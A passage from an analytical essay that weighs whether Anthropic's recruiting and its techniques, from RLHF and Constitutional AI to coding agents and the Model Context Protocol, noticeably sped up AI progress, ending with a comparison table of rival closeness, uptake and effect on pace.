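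The effect of a hire also depends on the job. Zarkesh joined largely because he believed in Anthropic's founding premise, but his work on computer use was capabilities research, so his concern for safety led him to help build a more powerful product. According to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith had led a team that studied how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, and he left to help design Claude's character. Anthropic gained little capabilities labour from him, but an outside organisation lost an experienced analyst of AI risk.

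Some researchers would have worked at the frontier anyway. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, moved to Anthropic in May 2024, so his move did not add a safety researcher to the frontier. In November 2026, Anthropic transferred staff towards alignment. That transfer could not have happened if those employees had never joined a frontier company, though some of them might have been doing safety research elsewhere all along.

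Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic. This makes the initial decision to join more important, because a researcher who comes for safety and moves to product work is likely to stay. It also means that most of the people best placed to judge the company's effect still work there. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, which discusses whether Anthropic shortens timelines, gives an example of how much depends on their beliefs. Its writer and Zac Hatfield-Dodds agreed that a 15% chance that aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more would be enough to change their view of the company's strategy. Hatfield-Dodds put it at about 5%. The writer suspected that employees had biased reasons for low estimates, but found it harder than expected to prove them wrong.

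Nobody has published the records needed to determine Anthropic's effect on talent, such as what its recruits did before joining, what other job offers they had, and how many moved between safety and capabilities work. Anthropic could collect most of this from its own staff.

### How the techniques compare

The table rates the founders' work at OpenAI separately from Anthropic's. A rival counts as close if it would probably have had an equivalent within about a year. Uptake means documented use by other developers, whether or not they could have found a substitute. The last column rates confidence that AI progress would have been noticeably slower without the work.

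| Technique | How close rivals were | Documented uptake | Confidence in a noticeable effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws and GPT-3 (at OpenAI) | Ahead on the basic law; well behind on willingness to spend | Strong; competitors copied the approach and its mistake | Fairly high for the spending, low for the law |
| RLHF (at OpenAI) | Close on chat assistants; few independent teams using RLHF | Strong; many leading chat models used it | Medium |
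| RLHF (at Anthropic) | Level or ahead; OpenAI had its own version | Moderate; Meta used the comparison data | Low |
| Constitutional AI | Close; several teams had similar parts | Strong for AI feedback, weaker for written principles | Low to medium |
| Interpretability | Mixed; older memory tests pointed the same way | Moderate; several new network designs cite it | Low |
| Coding agents | Level or ahead; others had already released them | Weak as evidence of copying, despite very wide use | Low for copying, medium for revenue and competition |
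| Model Context Protocol | Close; models could already call outside tools | Very strong; the main competitors adopted it by name | Low for models' abilities, medium for the spread of agents |
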